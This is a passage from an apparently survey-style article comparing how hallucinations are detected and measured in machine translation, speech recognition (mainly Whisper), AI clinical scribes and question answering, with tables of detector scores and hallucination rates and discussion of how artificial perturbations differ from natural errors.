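| COMET-QE | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Large language model trained on synthetic errors | 45.6 | 93.3 |
| Translation model's own probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |

This is good evidence that some internal symptoms of hallucination carry over from altered inputs to unaltered ones. The large model trained on synthetic errors did almost as well on talks but worse than guessing on law, so its result on talks alone would have been misleading.

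Xu and colleagues tested on natural text, but under somewhat unusual conditions. They chose legal text and talks because they expected their systems, trained largely on other material, to hallucinate more on them, and they selected mostly translations with poor automatic scores. Hallucinations made up 45% of the German–English set and 27% of the English–Chinese set.

They also ran a small check under more realistic conditions, translating 10,000 English news sentences into Chinese. Of the 20 translations that the classifier ranked as most suspicious, 9 were hallucinations. Counting only translations flagged by both the classifier and LASER gave 9, of which 8 were hallucinations. Using the large language model in place of LASER gave 12, of which 10 were hallucinations. These results are encouraging for a setting where hallucinations are rare, but nobody read the other translations, so the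 number of missed hallucinations is unknown.

### Why log-probability did well in one study and badly in another

An AUC of 37.7 means that the German–English model usually gave hallucinations a higher probability than the other translations, the opposite of what the earlier study suggested. Xu and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that faithful translations containing rare words could have low probabilities, while hallucinations made of common words could have high ones.

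Log-probability is probably an even weaker detector on unfamiliar text. Wang and Sennrich found that, under domain shift, a system gives similar probabilities to the later words of a correct translation and of an unrelated sentence. Log-probability may therefore lose much of its value where hallucinations are most frequent. The comparison groups also differed. The 2022 study used log-probability to pick out the worst translations from a mostly good collection, while the later test used it to separate hallucinations from translations that already looked suspicious.

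*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) used a low total source contribution to detect natural hallucinations, which doubled detection accuracy on the most severe cases. Xu and colleagues had found that this total was no lower in hallucinations from altered inputs. The two groups used different systems and calculated contributions differently, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Still, a researcher who had looked only at altered inputs might have discarded a useful detector.

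### A direct comparison in 18 translation directions

Most of this evidence came from one or two language pairs. To cover more, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) collected translations from a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB for *HalOmi*. They paired English with five languages that have ample data and three that have little, and Spanish with Yoruba, translating each pair in both directions. The sentences came from Wikipedia-style text and, in most directions, also from comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. The researchers picked some translations at random and others because detectors had given them suspicious scores.

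Professional translators marked words with no counterpart in the source and graded each hallucination by length, from one or two words (the mildest grade) to nearly the whole output (a full hallucination). *OTTAWA* (2024), which later used the dataset to test a detector based on word alignment, reports 2,865 examples, with 145 to 197 per translation direction. Results for a single direction are therefore much less certain than averages across directions.

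The researchers also made an artificial version to see whether it would lead to the same conclusions. They weakened the part of NLLB that passes information from the source to the decoder by multiplying its output by 0.3, and had the new translations annotated in the same way. For each detector, the score below is the share of translation pairs with different grades that it put in the right order, where chance is 0.5.

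| Detector | Natural hallucinations | Artificial hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| LaBSE, similarity in meaning | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| COMET-QE | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Total source contribution | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Unusual attention | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Source contribution was the best detector on the artificial data, but log-probability beat it on the natural data. The reversal remained when Dale and colleagues gave both sets the same mix of error types, text sources and languages, probably because weakening the connection to the source creates the symptom that source contribution measures.

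Dale and colleagues conclude that findings from artificial data probably do not transfer to natural hallucinations. Their table supports a narrower conclusion. The best detection method on artificial data was not the best on natural hallucinations, but LaBSE came second and unusual attention last on both. The artificial test also altered the network instead of the input, so the result may not apply to hallucinations caused by misspellings.

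Detectors can also fail to transfer between natural datasets. The method based on unusual attention worked well on the German–English hallucinations but was close to chance on NLLB's translations. In most of NLLB's attention heads, about 75% of attention went to the end-of-sentence token, which may have hidden more informative differences, but leaving that token out did not help much.

The best detector also depended on the language. For well-resourced languages, the best score was 0.89, and methods that use an external model did about as well as those that use the translation model's own signals. For languages with little data, the best score was 0.79, and most external methods did much worse, probably because they were trained on too little data in those languages. The exception was BLASER 2.0-QE, a similarity measure trained on many languages, which matched the best methods for well-resourced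 languages and beat them for languages with little data.

### Whether models keep their ranking

Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) measured hallucination in multilingual models with and without altered inputs, so their results allow a rough test of whether rankings transfer. The rates for unaltered inputs come from Wikipedia sentences translated in 64 directions, into and out of English. The researchers flagged detached hallucinations by their low source contribution and oscillatory ones by repeated phrases. The table gives average rates, with the median across directions in brackets where it differs greatly from the average.

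| Model | Little training data (16 directions) | Medium (38) | Much (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 2.35% (0.57%) | 0.055% | 0.005% |
| M2M-100, small | 15.20% (2.86%) | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M-100, medium | 12.53% (1.42%) | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M-100, large | 11.22% (2.19%) | 0.034% | 0 |

For languages with little data, the large M2M-100 model had the lowest average hallucination rate of the three M2M-100 models on undisturbed text, but the highest rate in the perturbation test. A developer who chose the model most stable under small input changes would have picked the medium one.

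The reversal is less certain than it looks. Under perturbation, the large model failed on about 25 sentences, the small one on about 22 and the medium one on about 7, out of roughly 8,400 altered sentences each, so the large and small models are effectively tied. The averages for undisturbed translation depend heavily on a few translation directions with very bad results. By the median, the medium model did best, as it had under perturbation.

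The models' ranking also depends on the direction of translation. Averaged across all languages, the large model hallucinated the most of the three on undisturbed text when translating into English (2.5%, against 1.8% for the small model) and the least when translating out of English (3.2%, against 6.2%). The perturbation test covered only translation out of English, so this difference does not explain why the large model did badly in that test.

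Other differences between the two tests also limit the comparison. They share 29 languages, but only the natural test includes Azerbaijani, Pashto and Tamil, and only the perturbation test includes Afrikaans and Tagalog. The perturbation test used sentences that every model translated well, whereas the natural test included the sentences that were hardest for them. The detection rules also differed, but this may matter less, since Guerreiro and colleagues report in the final version of the study that their rules for natural hallucinations would have caught about 85% of the failures under perturbation. A firmer answer would require running every model on the same sentences, with and without alterations, and using the same detection rule throughout.

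For languages with little data, SMaLL100 had a lower average hallucination rate than the large model in both tests, so that part of the ranking held. This doesn't show that SMaLL100 translates better, because a model can stay close to the source and still translate it badly. In the M2M-100 models, languages with higher quality scores had clearly lower hallucination rates (correlations from −0.80 to −0.85), but the relationship was much weaker in SMaLL100 (−0.39).

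Larger models hallucinated less often but still weren't good backups for smaller ones in the same family. When one M2M-100 model produced a detached hallucination, another often hallucinated on the same sentence, perhaps because they had learned from the same data. Switching to NLLB or a GPT model improved the translations much more than switching within the family, and almost eliminated oscillatory hallucinations.

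### Unwanted additions in commercial translation

Translation companies now use language models, whose errors can look quite different. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) studied these errors at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. They use the term "overgeneration" for any output beyond the translation itself. The term covers hallucinations, but also refusals to translate swear words, opening remarks such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation in Italian:" and explanations that a human translator might reasonably add.

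The hardest cases are additions of a word or two. In one example, an English sentence mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation names the country as North Korea. The addition is plausible in context, but it could cause political trouble in some settings.

The company tried two detectors. The first is a quality model trained on about 850,000 translations and then on synthetic overgenerations. The second matches words in the translation to words in the source and flags any run of two or more words without a match. The table gives precision followed by recall (the share of overgenerations found). Two of the sets contain nothing but overgenerations, so every flag there is correct and only recall is informative.

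| Test set | Overgenerations | Quality model | Word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic opening remarks | 695 of 695 | recall 22% | recall 100% |
| Examples from the company's development work | 239 of 955 | 98%, 54% | 20%, 34% |
| Additions of a few words | 22 of 197 | 100%, 18% | 22%, 77% |
| Public language-model translations | 54 of 4,901 | 86%, 80% | 89%, 100% |
| Older German–English hallucinations | 380 of 380 | recall 25% | recall 61% |

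Word matching was perfect on synthetic remarks, while the quality model did poorly. But the quality model did better than word matching on examples from development work and on 92 translations from a customer project, 71 of which had overgenerations. On the customer set, the quality model had 100% precision and 87% recall. Flagging every translation that either detector caught raised recall to 100% and lowered precision to 96%. A company that relied on the synthetic test alone would have kept the worse detector for that customer, although the customer set is small and consists mostly of known problems.

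The false-positive rate of word matching also varied widely between test sets. Word matching wrongly flagged about 7 of 4,847 sound outputs in the public translations, but 59 of 175 in the set with small additions. The sets covered different languages, and the public one included translations that human evaluators had given perfect scores, which are easier to recognise as sound. Many of the 59 false alarms arose because Italian needed several words for one English word, as when "get" became "avranno a disposizione". Only three were helpful explanations that a human translator might add.

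The older set, from the 2022 study, contains natural translations, although Vasileva and Sim remark that it looks synthetic because "The staff were very friendly and helpful" appears as the output 104 times. Because this sentence makes up more than a quarter of the set, a detector's score depends heavily on whether the detector recognises it. They also count 380 examples, whereas the original study reported 294 hallucinations, and find that some are incomplete translations with nothing added. Some of the detectors' apparent misses may therefore be correct decisions.

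### Training a model on its own natural errors

Tang and colleagues started from hallucinations that BLASER 2.0-QE had flagged in ALMA-7B-R's translations of ordinary news, rather than from artificial errors. They sampled 40 new translations of each flagged sentence from the same model and used LaBSE to pick the one closest in meaning to the source. In tests, this removed 99.6% of the flagged hallucinations on average. Switching to a larger NLLB model removed 96.5%. As in the 2022 study, the model could usually translate the sentence properly on another attempt.

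They used the resulting pairs to fine-tune the model. For a source x with a good translation g and a hallucination h, the training minimises

−log π(g | x) − log σ(β × log [π(g | x) / π(h | x)]),

where π is the probability the model gives to a translation, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the comparison. The first term makes the good translation more probable, and the second widens its lead over the hallucination. The researchers also gave extra weight to pairs with a larger difference in quality.

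After fine-tuning, the average rate of flagged translations on about half a million new sentences per language fell from 0.127% to 0.005%, a reduction of 96%. General translation quality dropped slightly, but mixing in ordinary training examples recovered nearly all of the loss. In French, Italian and Spanish, which the fine-tuning had not covered, the rate fell from 0.273% to 0.030%.

The same detector selected the training examples and measured the improvement, which may exaggerate the effect. With a less strict cut-off, the rate fell from 1.07% to 0.27%, a reduction of 75%. That cut-off also catches milder errors, so a smaller reduction is not surprising. A separate check with the repeated-phrase rule confirmed that hallucinations had become rarer.

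Large natural test sets in several languages also revealed a failure that an average over a few hundred sentences could have hidden. When Tang and colleagues trained with only the second term of the formula, the number of flagged translations fell in four languages but rose from 186 to 83,836 in Russian.

Between 58% and 86% of ALMA-7B-R's natural hallucinations were oscillatory, depending on the language, whereas none of ChatGPT's failures were in the earlier test under perturbation. The models differ greatly, so this does not show that altering the input changes the kind of error, only that the absence of oscillatory failures in ChatGPT does not extend to all language models.

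Some natural triggers resembled the artificial ones. Phrases in capital letters were associated with hallucination in Czech and Russian, and quotation marks in Czech, Russian and Chinese. Web addresses had a significant effect only in Chinese. The sentences that led to hallucinations differed almost entirely between languages. Of more than 2,000 that did so in Chinese, at most 17 also did in any one of the other four languages, so a set of difficult sentences for one language would be of little use for testing another.

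## Noise, silence and unfamiliar recordings in speech recognition

Many speech recognisers pair an encoder with a decoder, as translation systems do, but take a recording instead of a source sentence. Most research on hallucination in speech recognition concerns Whisper, a family of models that OpenAI first released in 2022.

If a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, so the decoder has to output the end-of-transcript token at the first step. In *The Null Token Knows* (2026), Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 nearly always gave this token a higher score for recordings without speech than for recordings with it (an AUC of 99.9%). But for recordings without speech, a word often scored higher than the end-of-transcript token, so the model produced text anyway.

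One explanation is Whisper's training data, 680,000 hours of internet audio that nobody had checked by hand. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, point out that silence, noise or music in such data may be paired with unrelated text. Frieske and Shi's experiments with wrong transcripts showed that mismatched audio and text can cause hallucinations.

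Word error rate is a poor measure of hallucination because it counts an invented word the same as a misheard one. Whisper medium transcribed the air traffic instruction "lufthansa four three nine three descend to flight level two seven zero" as "Lufthansa 4393, descent flight level 270." The word error rate is 75%, mostly because numbers written as digits count as errors, even though the transcript contains nothing invented.

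Transcripts with low error rates can also contain hallucinations. At the end of one interview in *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), Whisper added a subtitle credit that nobody had spoken. A few extra words like these barely change the error rate of a whole conversation. In short clips from company earnings calls, *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) found hallucinations in transcripts with an error rate as low as 6.25%, equivalent to one wrong word in 16.

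### Twenty recognisers on unfamiliar recordings

Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, tested 20 recognisers on up to 1,000 clips from each of 13 collections. They gave GPT-4o mini the correct text and each transcript, and asked it to classify the transcript as a hallucination, another kind of error or no error. The hallucination error rate (HER) is

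HER = transcripts classified as hallucinations / all transcripts.

Their measure of degradation is the difference from LibriSpeech, a collection of clearly read audiobooks:

HER degradation = HER on the new collection − HER on LibriSpeech.

The next table gives Whisper large-v3's word error rate and the HER of three models. HuBERT has no separate decoder that writes text word by word, while Qwen2-Audio passes the sound to a large language model.

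| Recordings | Whisper large-v3, word errors | Whisper large-v3, HER | HuBERT, HER | Qwen2-Audio, HER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Earnings calls | 3.4% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% | 12.0% | 22.8% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% | 29.5% | 14.9% |
| Legal speech | 18.8% | 15.4% | 20.4% | 37.1% |
| Air traffic control | 65.3% | 17.6% | 11.0% | 35.7% |
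| Adversarial noise | 33.3% | 49.8% | 100.0% | 46.7% |

Whisper's degradation on legal speech is 15.1 percentage points (15.4 − 0.3). It made more word errors on meeting speech than on legal speech but hallucinated less, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

Atwany and colleagues describe every shift as natural except the deliberate distortions, but some of the recordings are staged. Actors played the patients in the medical consultations, and the air traffic recordings come from simulations. The legal collection is named after the Supreme Court, yet the paper lists its sources as audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube. The rates show how the models respond to unfamiliar speech, but they are weak evidence about actual clinics, control towers or courts.

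The rates also depend on the judge, GPT-4o mini. Atwany and colleagues checked it by having two people classify each of 500 transcripts. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator on 60% of them, and the two annotators agreed with each other on 71%. These figures include agreement by chance. GPT-4o mini agreed more often with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash (78%), than with people, so the two models may share some mistakes. The sample included only transcripts with word error rates above 60%, so the check did not cover hallucinations in otherwise accurate transcripts.

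*HALAS* is a harder test of these judges because its annotators listened to the recordings and marked only text with no phonetic connection to the sound. On Whisper large-v3's transcripts, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 30.1% and a recall of 62.6%, although it had the correct text for comparison. It therefore flagged about 2.1 times as many transcripts as the annotators did (recall divided by precision). Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged only about 0.7 times as many, so the choice of judge could change the measured rate threefold. Part of the disagreement between the judges and the annotators may come from the definition of hallucination, since Atwany and colleagues' instructions also count a serious change of meaning, which could include some misheard words.

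### Distance from familiar speech

Atwany and colleagues also asked whether hallucination increases steadily as recordings become less like LibriSpeech. They measured the distance with

D = (1/L) × Σₗ ‖E[hₗˢ] − E[hₗᵗ]‖²,

where L is the number of layers in a network, hₗˢ and hₗᵗ are its internal representations of the source and target collections at layer l, and E is the average. They call this central moment discrepancy, a name for measures that also compare higher moments such as variance. The formula printed in the paper compares only the averages. By that formula, a collection with the same average as LibriSpeech but far more varied speech would be at distance zero.

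The correlation between distance and hallucination was 0.91. Atwany and colleagues don't state how many points they used to calculate it, but each point is one collection, and they report results for 12 collections besides LibriSpeech. If they used 12 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.97, so the relationship is probably strong, but its exact strength is uncertain. The collections also differ in noise, accent, vocabulary and speaking style, so we can't tell from the correlation which difference causes the hallucinations.

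Adversarial noise, which attackers compute to mislead a recogniser, produced the highest hallucination error rate (HER) for every model. Atwany and colleagues also tested milder changes, which had a smaller effect. They took 1,000 clips from the other collections and added quiet noise, changed the speed by up to 10%, or shifted the pitch by up to two semitones. For the Whisper and Seamless models, changes of pitch and speed raised the HER by about 242%, and noise raised it by about 142%. For wav2vec2, an older design without a text-generating decoder, the increase was about 50%.

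The models ranked differently under adversarial noise than on unfamiliar speech. Of the 17 models in the main results, Qwen2-Audio had the lowest HER under adversarial noise but the second highest on legal speech. HuBERT had the highest HER under adversarial noise but the lowest on air traffic control speech. The adversarial ranking would therefore have been little help in choosing a recogniser for either kind of speech.

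### Recordings with no speech in them

Hallucinations are easy to count in recordings without speech, because any words in the transcript are invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) used 301,317 such recordings. The researchers took most of them from public sound collections, removed files whose labels suggested voices or music, and added artificial noise and silence. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the recordings.

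The ten most common outputs made up over half of the hallucinations, with "thank you" accounting for 25% and "thanks for watching" for another 10%. Some hallucinations were subtitle credits, such as "subtitles by the amara org community", which suggests that the training data included video subtitles. A few were obscene or threatening.

Later measurements of the same model range from 62% to 100%.

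| Study | Recordings | What counts | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues (2025) | 301,317 sounds, noises and silences | Any letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Four collections of sounds and noise | The model's filter treats the clip as speech | 63.1% to 95.2% |
| Borodin and colleagues | 630 clips of silence, noise and music | Any letters, apart from labels such as "[music]" | 77.0% |
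| Zolkepli | 42 clips of silence or faint room noise | Words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | The same 42 clips | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 other sounds | Words | 89.9% |

The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on the counting rule. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), the rate on the 42 quiet clips is 100% if a lone full stop counts as a hallucination and 61.9% if it doesn't. Aparin and colleagues counted a clip if Whisper's built-in filter would have let the output through, without examining the text. The filter does so when the model assigns a high enough probability either to speech being present or to the words it produced. By that rule, which model hallucinated less depended on the type of noise. Whisper small had a lower rate than large-v3 on street sounds (67% against 95%) but a higher rate on another collection of noises (79% against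 63%).

Clip length also affects how often the model hallucinates. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds to different lengths and found hallucinations in 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths.

Recognisers of different designs differ much more than the Whisper models do from one another. Borodin and colleagues ran 15 recognisers on their 630 clips. The six Whisper models wrote words for 74% to 99.7% of the clips, and two other models with decoders that generate text did so for 78% and 93%. The other seven can routinely write nothing, because they can output a "blank" for each short stretch of sound. They wrote words for 1.9% to 61.4% of the clips, usually short fragments instead of fluent sentences, and none of the seven wrote anything for silence.

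This advantage may not extend to real speech. Parakeet, a different model of the same broad type as the one with the 1.9% rate, hallucinated on 33.7% of the difficult earnings-call clips in *HALAS*, against 23.8% for Whisper large-v3. Most of Parakeet's hallucinations were minor, but a test on silence would have been a misleading guide to which model to choose.

### Recognisers built on large language models

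Several newer recognisers feed the encoded sound into a large language model. The evidence is mixed on whether a stronger language model invents more text when the audio contains little clear speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these recognisers on 1,000 clips of machine hum, wind, and speech too faint to transcribe. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the clips, and Fun-ASR for 29.3%. These rates are well below most of those for Whisper, but Xu and colleagues didn't report Whisper's result on these clips, so part of the difference may come from the recordings.

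Xu and colleagues' own system wrote text for only 4.5%. It estimates how reliable the sound is from moment to moment, and the language model gives less weight to the unreliable parts. They trained it partly on pure noise and built the test set themselves, so it may do less well on other kinds of noise.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares models on speech with parts masked out. A Qwen3 recogniser inserted 1,353 extra words, few of them repetitions, while Whisper small inserted about 38 times as many. Two Granite-Speech models, which also contain language models, inserted 7,689 and 10,187 extra words, and about half of those insertions were repetitive, much like Whisper's. The paper links the difference to how strongly each system compresses the audio before decoding it. That explanation rests on only a few model families, but the results show that using a large language model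 doesn't by itself determine how often a recogniser hallucinates.

Hallucination rates on unaltered speech again depend heavily on the type of recording. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B on speeches from the European Parliament and on CallHome, a collection of telephone conversations. Both models rarely hallucinated on the speeches, but the rate reached 20% on the calls. This rate is approximate because it comes from an automatic rule tuned to match a small number of human judgements.

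### Hallucinations in ordinary speech

The best-known measurement on ordinary speech comes from *Careless Whisper* (2024) by Koenecke and colleagues. According to Zolkepli's summary, they used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts (roughly 130) contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38% (about 50) were harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied a false authority.

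Transcripts of speakers with longer pauses contained more hallucinations. Long pauses are a symptom of aphasia, so the errors disproportionately affect people who already have difficulty making themselves understood. An experiment by Barański and colleagues makes it plausible that the pauses cause the hallucinations. They added other sounds before the speech, after it or both in 80 clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly. With one-second additions, 0.3% of the transcripts contained a loop or a phrase from a list of known hallucinations. The share rose to 11.9% with ten-second additions and 44.5% with thirty-second ones. Silence had a similar effect. However, pauses within speech are usually much shorter than thirty seconds. Whisper also processes sound in thirty-second windows, so some of the increase may come from exceeding that length.

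CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper retrained to transcribe speech word for word, including hesitations, seems to reduce hallucination. Its developers tested it on the AphasiaBank recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, and *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports no harmful hallucinations but repetitive loops on 10 recordings. However, if those recordings were chosen because Whisper had failed on them, almost any other model would look better. For example, when Zolkepli collected clips on which Whisper large-v3 had looped, the closely related turbo version looped on only 17% of them.

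The hallucination rate also depends on whether one counts clips or whole conversations. In the Swiss German study, 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations contained an invented sentence. In one of them, a woman described her mother's death, and Whisper added a sentence about "my wife, whom I loved so much". This 25% rate and the 1% rate for clips could reflect similar behaviour, because if each clip independently had a 1% chance of a hallucination, a conversation of 30 clips would have a 26% chance of containing at least one. However, 16 conversations are too few for a precise rate.

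*HALAS* examines these natural errors in more detail. Barański and colleagues ran 57,390 segments of earnings calls through seven recognisers and selected those on which the transcripts disagreed most. Annotators listened to 3,611 of these and found hallucinations in 21% to 44% of the transcripts, depending on the model. Because of this selection, the rates greatly overstate how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. However, annotators found hallucinations by Whisper large-v3 in 858 segments, so its rate across the whole collection was at least 1.5%, slightly above the rate on AphasiaBank.

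The models produced similar hallucinations on silence and speech, with "thank you", "okay" and "you" common in both. On average, a model's ten most frequent phrases accounted for 55% of its hallucinations on the earnings calls. Loops were much rarer, at about 1% of transcripts. Many of the invented words were harmless fillers, but GPT-4o mini rated more than a quarter of Whisper large-v3's hallucinations as severe distortions of meaning.

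### How a high rate on silence fits a low rate on speech

Zolkepli compared the two situations by running Whisper large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and applying the same rule to every transcript. The rule flags a transcript if it repeats a token at least six times in a row or contains words where separate software detects no speech.

| Collection | Kind of recording | Flagged |
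|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube clips, often with heavy background noise | 54.70% |
| AMI | Meetings recorded with distant microphones | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to the spoken parts | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 | Earnings calls | 0.39% |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 0.05% |
| People's Speech, clean part | Carefully selected speech | 0.01% |

The model is the same in every row, but the recordings contain very different amounts of sound without speech. AudioSet and GigaSpeech both draw on YouTube, yet the flagged share is more than a hundred times lower in GigaSpeech, whose makers had already removed most of the non-speech. If a recogniser writes text for 80% of clips without speech, and one clip in 80 has no speech, those clips alone produce an overall rate of 1%. Even an accurate rate measured on silence is therefore a poor guide to how often a recogniser will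 hallucinate in a service that rarely receives silence.

The rule misses some hallucinations during speech. It flagged 0.39% of the clips from Earnings-22, the same collection of calls in which human listeners found errors in at least 1.5% of segments. The large differences between collections are informative, but the low rates are probably underestimates.

### What voice-activity filtering changes

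Voice-activity detection software finds the parts of a recording that contain speech and passes only those to the recogniser. In a final test with new background sounds, Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in 21.3% of transcripts without filtering and 0.2% with a detector called Silero. The word error rate fell from 104.8% to 8.0%. An older detector, WebRTC, reduced hallucinations only to 12.5%, so knowing only that a product uses voice-activity detection is little help in judging how well it is protected.

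The researchers also tried deleting loops and known phrases from the finished transcript. This necessarily reduced the measured hallucination rate to zero, because their detector searched for the same loops and phrases. The word error rate is better evidence, and it fell to 17.1% with deletion alone and to 6.5% with deletion and Silero combined. Deletion can also remove real speech, such as "thank you", so the researchers left very common phrases off the list.

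Any method that makes a recogniser return nothing for non-speech can also remove real speech. Borodin and colleagues tested one such method, retraining only the part of Whisper small that scores the end-of-transcript token. On new recordings, the share of non-speech clips with invented words fell from 91.7% to 3.3%. But the model also returned nothing for 8% of clean speech clips, 39% of clips with accented speech and 43% of clips with loud background noise. A test on non-speech clips alone would have missed this loss. On their development recordings, a voice-activity detector gave a much better trade-off, reducing the rate of invented words from 96.2% to 1.3% while rejecting at most 10% of speech.

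Zolkepli found the same problem in a Malay version of Whisper that others had trained on non-speech sounds. It wrote words for only 9% of such sounds, but it recovered just 41% of short phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 70% for Whisper large-v3. Zolkepli's remedy was to train the model on both sounds with an empty transcript and synthetic speech containing the phrases it tends to invent. One version trained this way recovered 83% of the spoken phrases and wrote words for 48% of difficult real recordings without speech, down from 99.9%. However, its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398.

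Voice-activity filtering can do little to prevent hallucinations during speech. *HALAS* contains only clips with speech, so even a perfect voice-activity detector would have passed every clip to the recogniser.

### From transcripts to clinical notes

AI scribes, which doctors use to write up consultations, add another source of error because a language model turns the recogniser's transcript of the conversation into a clinical note. In *Beyond WER* (2026), researchers added controlled noise to the recordings given to such systems. Errors that matter for patient safety could increase even when the transcript became only slightly less accurate.

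*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, some recorded in British and American practices and others written for the test. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. Many of the failures concerned allergies or medication, and some notes of telephone calls presented the patient's own account as the result of a physical examination. These are failures of the whole product, so the 31.3% is not comparable with Whisper's 1%.

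The test conditions also contributed, because none of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would normally supply details such as the patient's name. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%. The results also depended on how errors were counted. Fox and colleagues started with 13,678 candidate errors, set aside the less important ones and had two AI models try to refute the rest, which left 618.

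Reports from clinicians confirm that hallucinations occur in daily work, but they don't give a reliable rate. In a trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff surveyed had noticed hallucinations, and a fifth of those said they were frequent. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) found that medication errors made up 18.5% of safety-related feedback on scribes in use. The first figure is a share of users, each of whom may have read many notes, and the second is a share of complaints, so neither gives a rate per note. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a study in an orthopaedic office, counted notes and found that one of 68 repeatedly contained a three-word phrase that nobody had spoken. With a single case, the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 8%.

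## Noisy prompts, documents and images in language model tests

A translation or transcript has a single source, which researchers can alter to induce more hallucinations. A language model's answers to open questions have to match the facts, and its input may include instructions, retrieved documents and images as well as the question. Researchers can alter any of these, or leave the input unchanged and select the questions on which models fail most often.

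### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

When a model answers an oddly worded question wrongly, the wording may have caused the error, or the model may not know the answer under any wording. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, separated these cases with a procedure much like the perturbation test in translation. They first collected six answers to each question: the model's most probable answer and five drawn at random. They treated the answer as known if all six matched the reference answer and as unknown if none did.

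The questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Three small open models from 2024 could answer about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and about a third of those from Natural Questions. Fewer than 6% of questions fell between the ones a model could answer and the ones it couldn't.

The researchers then put a new introduction in front of the known questions and asked them again. They used four groups of introductions:

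- Realistic: requests for help, and instructions of the kind that prompt-writing guides recommend.
- Truthful: instructions to give accurate answers.
- Persona: requests in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother or a bartender.
- Alice–Bob: a story in which Bob, the weaker of two students, only needs to pass a test. It contains deliberate misspellings such as "acheive" and "guss".

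The table gives the share of known questions that each model now answered wrongly.

| Model and questions | Realistic | Truthful | Persona | Alice–Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 5.2% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Natural Questions | 7.1% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 10.6% | 11.9% | 12.6% | 13.9% |
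| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 9.2% | 9.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% |

The misleading story raised the error rate by at most about three percentage points over the realistic prompts, so most of the errors did not depend on it. Errors occurred even when the prompt included an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate". With that instruction, Llama changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

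The introductions may not have caused all of these errors. Prompts in the first round included three solved examples, but those in the second included only one. In a separate check, removing all the examples changed the classification of about a fifth of the questions. A second round with one example and no introduction would show how much the introductions contributed. The Alice–Bob story also combines misspellings with permission to do badly, so its results don't show the effect of misspellings alone.

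Errors on questions Llama could answer were far less common than errors from missing knowledge. Llama could answer 66% of the TriviaQA questions but got 5.2% of those wrong with realistic prompts, or about 3.4% of all questions. It failed on another 31% in all six attempts. Reporting only the 5.2% would therefore understate how often the model is wrong.

To check that the two kinds of error have different causes, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which changes a model's internal state while it generates an answer. For a state E, they computed

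E′ = E + α(F − H),

where F is the average state for correct answers, H is the average for hallucinated ones and α sets the strength. Steering can't supply a fact that the model never learned, so it should help mainly with known questions. On TriviaQA it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the others. The difference supports the distinction, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

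Two models rarely made the same mistakes. On questions that both could otherwise answer, their errors overlapped by 9% to 16%. Even within one model, errors overlapped by only 29% to 47% between groups of prompts. A list of questions that one model answers wrongly would therefore be a poor test for another.

### How natural the prompts are

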